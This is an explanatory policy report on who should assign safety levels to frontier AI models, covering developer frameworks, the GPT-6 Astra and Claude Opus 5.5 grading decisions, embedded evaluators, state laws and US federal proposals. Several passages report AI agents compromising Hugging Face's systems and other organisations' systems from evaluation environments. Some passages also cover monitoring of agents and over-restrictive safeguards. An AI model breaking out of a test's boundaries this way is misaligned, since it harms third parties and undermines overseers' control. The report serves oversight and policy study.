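# What an external body would need to assign safety levels to frontier AI models

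## Who sets a model's safety level today

A safety level grades an AI model by how dangerous its capabilities are. The grade determines which safeguards the developer must have before it trains the model further, uses it inside the company or releases it. Safeguards include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on access, and protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model). Levels matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. As of October 2026, the companies that build these models write the levels, test their own models against them and announce the results. Some researchers, and at least one of the companies, would like an outside assessor to take over part of that work. The assessor's needs would depend on what the work involves, which two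 decisions from September 2026 show in some detail.

The idea of numbered safety levels comes from microbiology. Laboratories in the United States work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for organisms that do not make healthy adults ill. Level 4, for agents such as the Ebola virus, calls for sealed suits or cabinets and a building with its own air handling. Federal guidance describes the levels, but federal officials rarely assign them. The investigator who runs the project usually assesses the organism and the planned procedures and proposes a level, which the institution's own biosafety committee approves or changes. The government steps in directly only for listed agents and a few kinds of experiment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, borrowed the numbered levels for its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, and called them AI Safety Levels.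 As in microbiology, the institution that does the work chooses the level. But Anthropic also wrote the manual that defines the levels, which a university laboratory does not do.

### How the developers grade models now

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still used AI Safety Level Standards, which were sets of technical and operational measures that a model's capabilities could trigger. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped the numbered levels, and the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four capability thresholds instead.

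Two of Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, which Anthropic's model reports label CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence now holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic explains that such a model would let a well-funded team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The third threshold covers models with enough access and enough capacity for subterfuge to commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The fourth covers models that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress. For each threshold, Anthropic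 lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the second list if other companies don't. Anthropic keeps only one of its old terms, "ASL-3 protections", which now refers to a package of safeguards.

OpenAI uses two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes to it. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it, under *Preparedness Framework v2*. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar. It defines Critical Capability Levels, and a model that reaches one triggers stronger security and deployment controls.

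People inside the company make the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and management makes the final decision. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" on these reports, and the officer also approves individual deployment decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, are told of a Risk Report decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose the risk anyway.

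### GPT-6 Astra at Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations plus expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level.

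A model meets the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker does not know about) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, with no human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this version, Astra far outscored the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened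 operating system. It built a chain of exploits that broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine once someone opened a file. It also gained full control of the operating system, starting with an ordinary user's rights.

That is strong evidence, but it isn't conclusive by itself, because the first condition refers to "many" critical systems and the published expert work covers one browser and one operating system. Somebody had to judge that generalising from these two to "many" was sound. OpenAI did not name the experts or the person or committee who made that judgement.

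Because of Astra's safety level, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests for its release (91.5% of those in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol), added monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop unauthorised actions, and at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might also stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, mostly because its agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August under new security requirements.

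OpenAI released the model on 3 September, two days after the designation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. A Critical grade therefore does not ban release, but it requires the company to satisfy itself that its safeguards are good enough. For a long time, it was unclear what safeguards would be good enough at this level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, complained that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

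### Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1

Three weeks later, Anthropic faced a closer decision in biology and chemistry. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model on 22 September, puts the model at CB-1, not CB-2.

The CB-1 half is more a precaution than a finding. Anthropic summarises these documents on its Transparency Hub. In the entry for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the company concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold (Anthropic, 2026). It treats capable models as if they do. Anthropic handled Opus 5.5 the same way because it was about as capable as models already treated like this.

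For CB-2, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, which it had placed below the threshold three weeks earlier. The two performed similarly across the evaluations. Expert red-teamers, people who probe a model for dangerous abilities, found that Opus 5.5 still had the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise in the area failed to notice. Anthropic concluded that a model with these faults could not substitute for a rare specialist. CB-2 has no cutoff score, but for the fourth threshold, on automated research, Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would reach 85% on an internal test of real engineering problems. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%.

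Under the policy, the deployment decision belonged to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Outsiders contributed to the evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and the firm Frontier Design among those who tested the model before release. But the METR findings that Anthropic cites to support its thresholds concern automated AI research, not weapons.

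Anthropic then released the model with ASL-3 protections and a wider set of biology filters that also restrict research with both harmful and beneficial uses. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), biologists whose work the filters hinder can apply to a verification programme, and Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model.

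### Three acts and a separate judgement

Assigning a safety level requires writing the criteria, measuring the model, and deciding whether the measurements meet the criteria. For both Astra and Opus 5.5, a single company did all three, with some outside help on the measuring. These tasks can be split among different parties, as in biosafety, where federal agencies write the criteria, the investigator assesses the work, and a committee decides.

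Whoever writes the criteria has considerable influence over the result. On 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy, Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors. Under the new wording, it must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists, which is strictly harder. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the revision a weakening of the policy. Anthropic may well be right that scarce expertise is the real bottleneck. Still, when it kept Opus 5.5 below CB-2 four months later, the reason it gave was that the model could not substitute for scarce expertise. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to judge the same red-team results against a different standard, and the model might have crossed the threshold. An external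 assessor with the power to measure and decide, but not to write the criteria, would have had to apply the new threshold.

Developers share measurement with outsiders more readily than any other part of assigning a safety level, but how they measure depends on earlier decisions. Anthropic ran only automated tests of Claude Haiku 5.5's abilities in chemistry and biology, with no human experts or participants, because it had already judged that this smaller model was not at the frontier. Measurement also seldom removes the need for judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its then-current threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

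Outsiders have less power over the final decision than over any other step. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers of its Risk Reports receive a version with almost no redactions, have 30 days to comment and may publish their disagreements, but they have no veto. Anthropic must commission such a review only when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one. GovAI judged that the new reports are useful but still rely largely on self-reporting. Yet Anthropic writes in the same policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and "which such arguments are adequate".

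Governments have begun to take on individual parts of assigning safety levels. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs federal agencies to set a cyber threshold for what it calls "covered frontier models". The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its systemic-risk class once the model's training compute exceeds a fixed amount.

All three acts also involve an implicit judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient. A capability level describes what the underlying model can do, so Anthropic runs those tests without the safeguards it adds to its products. Whether the safeguards are sufficient depends on the product around the model, including how often jailbreaks succeed, who gets access, and how well the weights are guarded. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrate the difference. They are the same model with different safeguards,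 and both count as CB-1, but the public can use Fable while only approved users can use Mythos.

The level also doesn't determine exactly which safeguards a model gets. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is CB-1 as well, but Anthropic released it without the wider biology filters it put on Opus 5.5. Safeguards can change after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests. It did this because of false positives, not because of any new finding about the model's abilities. An assessor whose job ended after approving the level in June would have had no say in that change. An assessor who also had to approve the safeguards would have to keep working for as long as the model is on sale, which is a much larger job.

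### Who else could hold the decision

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe three options for who grades a model. Their question is which users may access which class of model, but the choice of decision-maker is the same. Developers can assign the grade under published frameworks, as they do today, which is fast but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. An independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, can certify the grade against published evaluations and the developer's own declarations. Toh and Jain prefer the third option and add that the three can be combined.

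Their case for it is short, and they do not test whether such a body could do the work. Their third option also leaves open whether the body should be a public agency or a private firm that a government licenses, and these differ in who pays them and what they can compel. In either form, a body outside the developer would need six things before it could assign levels that hold:

1. Legal authority to demand evidence and to make its decision binding.
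2. Access to the model before release, including without its safeguards.
3. Staff and computing power to run serious tests or check the developer's.
4. Enough time between receiving the model and the planned release.
5. Protection for the developer's secrets and for hazardous findings.
6. A way for the developer to contest the result.

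## The case for leaving the decision to developers

Developers already have most of the six things on that list. They have the model and every earlier version of it, employ the people who trained it, and control the computers it runs on. They can grade it without revealing their secrets to anyone. They don't need a law to give them access or a process for appealing their own decisions. The companies that want to keep the decision cite these advantages, though they accept that outsiders should check some of the work.

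### What developers can do that outsiders can't

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's version of the argument. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023 to share safety practices. The Forum argues that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes, because internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they built them.

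To repeat a developer's test, an outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Even small differences in the prompts or settings can change the result. The Forum warns that outsiders often can't get all of this, and that developers can't safely share some of their techniques and infrastructure.

Developers can also test a model long before it is finished. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including during development. Early testing matters because models can be dangerous before release, which is why METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage risk. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. An assessor who received the finished model a few weeks before launch would have started work after the attack.

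Developers can also act faster than an outside body. OpenAI went public about Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion. Such a body would have had to receive the evidence, understand it and agree on a decision first.

Finally, each outside tester adds another place where incidents can occur. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its external testing partners had identified incidents in which model activity went beyond a test's intended boundaries. METR reported two security incidents the same month. Attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

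The security argument is the weakest of these, because the developers' own test environments have failed in the same way. The Hugging Face attack is one example. Anthropic has reported four others, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from evaluation environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The argument from knowledge is much better, but it mainly supports letting the developer do the measuring. Deciding whether the measurements meet a written threshold requires expertise in weapons or hacking at least as much as familiarity with the training run. The Forum concedes that developers may lack data and expertise in classified fields. It also expects outside reviewers to catch faulty reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence against it.

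Speed is a weaker reason to leave the decision to developers than it seems, because a developer could still pause training or add safeguards while it waited for an outside body's ruling. The ruling would constrain the developer only if it set a higher level than the developer wanted.

### The outside checks this position accepts

The Forum says outsiders can repeat the developer's tests, review its reasoning, try their own methods and attacks, or supply expertise the company lacks. It recommends more of this as a model approaches a dangerous threshold. For example, if a developer reports that its model falls just below the threshold for autonomous AI research, the Forum thinks it helpful for someone else to rerun those tests. But developers choose when and how deeply to involve assessors, whose recommendations "inform developer decision-making". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem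 with external testing* (2025) likewise describes outside evaluations as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on the usual terms. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). In return, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. To its credit, METR disclosed this at the top of the summary, but readers still can't tell whether OpenAI's review changed anything.

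### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence. Under the one-page accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for putting these in place, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

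| Layer | What the company should do | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
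| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports of the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The external auditor checks whether the company's controls work. None of the four layers requires anyone to check whether the company assigned a model the right safety level. A company could therefore pass its audit even if the auditor thought the level was too low.

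The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. According to National Law Review, it sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors and does not require companies to publish the audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected to the statement that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. He wrote that any government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise.

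The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a closing passage in which the companies declare themselves "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. The December dates also let outsiders check whether each company has hired an auditor by New Year, though a company that misses a date breaks no law.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could answer the complaint that each developer writes its own criteria. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that joint standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

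### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories had already made a more ambitious promise. In September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including desks, badges and company laptops. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

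By 15 October, six employees of the outside evaluator METR had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions from their reports but can't veto their findings, and METR may dispute a redaction in public. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It's not clear that the embedded team wrote them, since METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports from outside for a year.

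*Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, from UA.News, reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily.

METR's terms are also the best that Anthropic offers. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and only evaluators in the upper two can publish without its approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, the subject of the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. SecureBio therefore still needs Anthropic's permission to publish on the question that decides those levels, although Anthropic has said it will consider widening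 SecureBio's rights after the review.

OpenAI acted later and promised less. On 16 November, it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. The assessors are to receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished models.

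The projects are narrow. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, a smaller job than it had proposed. Transluce has about six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

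thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that these terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain staff, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. The first projects also concern alignment and safeguards, so none of them would test a capability grade like the one OpenAI gave Astra. The published plans describe future work, and the signing alone does not show that any of the four has begun. METR and Redwood Research had, however, already spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and reported several new weaknesses in October.

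### What state law makes developers publish

California and New York add a legal duty of transparency. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. A year later the state passed SB 53, which Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls the first US law to regulate frontier developers.

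California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that explains how it sets its danger thresholds, tests models against them and chooses safeguards. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and describes any role outside evaluators played. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar publication duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while Illinois has gone further by requiring audits.

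Supporters of this approach think publication is a better tool than rules about what to build. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Under a transparency requirement, developers still choose the safety level but must explain how they chose it.

### When the company changes its mind

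The main objection is that nobody outside the company can overrule a level or stop the company from changing what a level requires. Anthropic changed its own requirements in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's reason was that a company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, but it depends on competitors carrying on, so it would be much weaker if someone could require all the leading developers to stop at the same point. No developer can arrange that by grading its own models, which helps to explain why Anthropic's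 policy favours third-party judgement for the industry as a whole.

Defenders of self-assessment reply that developers who make false statements about safety may be breaking the law. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. General consumer law may also apply, and California is now testing this in court. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the complaint calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

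California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), but no court has ruled yet. The state wants $2,500 for each violation, which is trivial for OpenAI. It also wants the company to surrender any profits from the conduct at issue, and court orders to change that conduct, which might not be trivial.

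Even if California wins, the reply answers only part of the objection. A court can punish a company for lying about a level, but usually only after the model is in use and someone has discovered the lie. A company that honestly grades its model too low has not lied, and SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic did not deceive anyone in February either, since it published the new policy. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the developer does not need anyone's permission to make the change.

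## The case for a government assessor

A government could give a model a higher safety level than its developer wants and make that level binding. The outside checks that developers accept today all depend on an invitation. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic asked it to, and any developer can choose not to invite outside assessors. A law could open every frontier model to inspection, even if its developer objected.

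Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat in the House of Representatives, wants such a law. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he acknowledged that "good actors" had worked quickly with the government to protect vulnerable organisations after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but he doubted that every developer would always do the same.

Governments also hold classified information about threats. Whether a model would help someone build a weapon depends partly on what hostile groups already know and which defences they could already beat. Intelligence agencies know more about this than any AI company, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers may lack data in classified fields. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace government reviews because they lack capacity and security clearances, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

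These two arguments don't show that government employees must run the tests. The state has to supply the legal power and control access to secret information, but it can give clearances to private contractors, and a law can force a company to give access to a private assessor as easily as to an official.

The argument from accountability is harder to rebut. A decision that a model is safe enough to release exposes millions of people to a risk they did not choose. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group answers to the company's management, but if a government official makes the decision, legislators can question the official, courts can review the decision, and voters can remove the government responsible.

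The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) contrasts AI with cars. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. But American carmakers certify their own cars against those standards, and the agency checks some cars afterwards and can order recalls. A government can therefore write the criteria and overrule the manufacturer without approving every product in advance.

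### From licensing proposals to voluntary testing

In 2023, many people expected governments to go further and license frontier models. In May, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to take the licence away. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards before and after release. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Critics objected that licences would protect the large companies that could afford to get them. Congress did not pass a licensing law, and governments instead set up institutes that test models by agreement.

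The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute, part of a government department, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. Its researchers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and try to break the models' safeguards.

Government testers can find weaknesses that a developer has missed, in time for them to be fixed before release. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, for example, UK AISI reportedly found ways around the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. But UK AISI was testing the safeguards, and OpenAI decided for itself how dangerous the underlying model was and whether the fixes were good enough.

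In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rebranded the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress has never formally authorised it.

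CAISI has also found security problems. According to OpenAI, in 2025 the centre discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The same year, the centre published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek easier to hijack and jailbreak than the American models used for comparison. It did not need DeepSeek's permission, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

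Both institutes depend on the developer's cooperation for models whose weights are secret. They have shown that government staff can do useful technical work, but they lack the power to compel developers to cooperate, and that power is the main reason to prefer a government assessor.

### How the June 2026 order classifies a model

The United States came closer to classifying models itself on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (the number comes from Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026)). The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a process with four steps:

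1. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, has 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The agencies choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the NSA makes the final determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.
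4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together.

Under the order, the government writes the criteria, measures the model and decides whether it meets them. In that respect, the order comes very close to having an outside body assign a safety level.

A classified benchmark is much less likely to leak into training data, which was OpenAI's worry about ExploitBench. But secrecy also means that developers may not know in advance whether their model will cross the threshold, as Ropes & Gray points out. The public can't judge whether the threshold is sensible either.

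The order falls short of external assignment of safety levels. It has one grade and covers only cyber capabilities, so it could not have been used to decide whether Claude Opus 5.5 belonged at CB-1 or CB-2. The grade doesn't require any particular safeguards. Developers can also decline to take part, and section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can still release a model immediately after the NSA finds that it is covered.

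An earlier draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with certain models, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The administration delayed signing while officials argued about how to balance oversight against innovation, and the final order cut the period to 30 days.

The framework may be less voluntary in practice than section 3(c) suggests. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers take part, it could become a standard that the rest feel pressure to meet. Developers also know that the administration has other tools. In the same month, it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to Mythos (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

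It is hard to say how voluntary the system is without seeing its rules. Agencies finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to UK AISI, because it would lose access to most of the frontier models it exists to test if American developers could not share them before release.

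### Mandatory review by the NSA

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require this kind of review. He introduced it on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.

Before first releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This range is wider than the June order's and includes the chemical and biological risks covered by Anthropic's CB thresholds.

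The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, New Jersey 101.5 reported when Gottheimer announced the bill in September. According to MeriTalk, the developer could then generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. The agency would not have to give the model a numbered level, but its recommendations would serve the same purpose because they would determine which safeguards the model needed.

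If the government did not finish the review in time, the developer could deploy anyway. Under American merger review, companies can similarly usually complete a deal once the waiting period ends, unless the authorities go to court. This rule would protect developers from an agency that never decides, but the NSA would lose its power over a model whenever it had too few staff or too many models to finish the review in time. If the clock kept running while the agency waited for missing information, a developer could gain by answering slowly. The rules on when the clock starts and stops would therefore matter about as much as the length of the review period.

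The review would also start too late to catch dangers that arise during development, such as the Hugging Face attack.

### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach. It would require no government test before release, but would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model at any stage, including training. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a single national standard to replace differing state rules.

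The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a count that includes later fine-tuning. It places more duties on larger developers. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit of its compliance. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed assessor, which would report to the government at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

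A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these assessors and set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. Regulations that are not yet written would determine whether loosening a filter, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in August, counts as a substantial change.

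Developers would still choose their own danger thresholds and decide whether a model had reached them. The Under Secretary could demand a better framework, but the bill doesn't let officials change a particular model's level.

The bill's strongest power is in section 8, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control.

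The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and last at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could then ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Developers could challenge a final order in court. Until a final order was issued, they could challenge a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Penalties could reach $10 million for each day of violation, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

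These orders could come close to assigning a level, because the Secretary could make a restriction depend on whether a model has particular safeguards. For example, an order might forbid a company to offer a model to the public until it had a certain kind of monitoring. But the Secretary could issue such an order only if the danger was present or impending. A model that its developer had graded one step too low, with somewhat weaker safeguards than it needed, would probably not pose such a danger.

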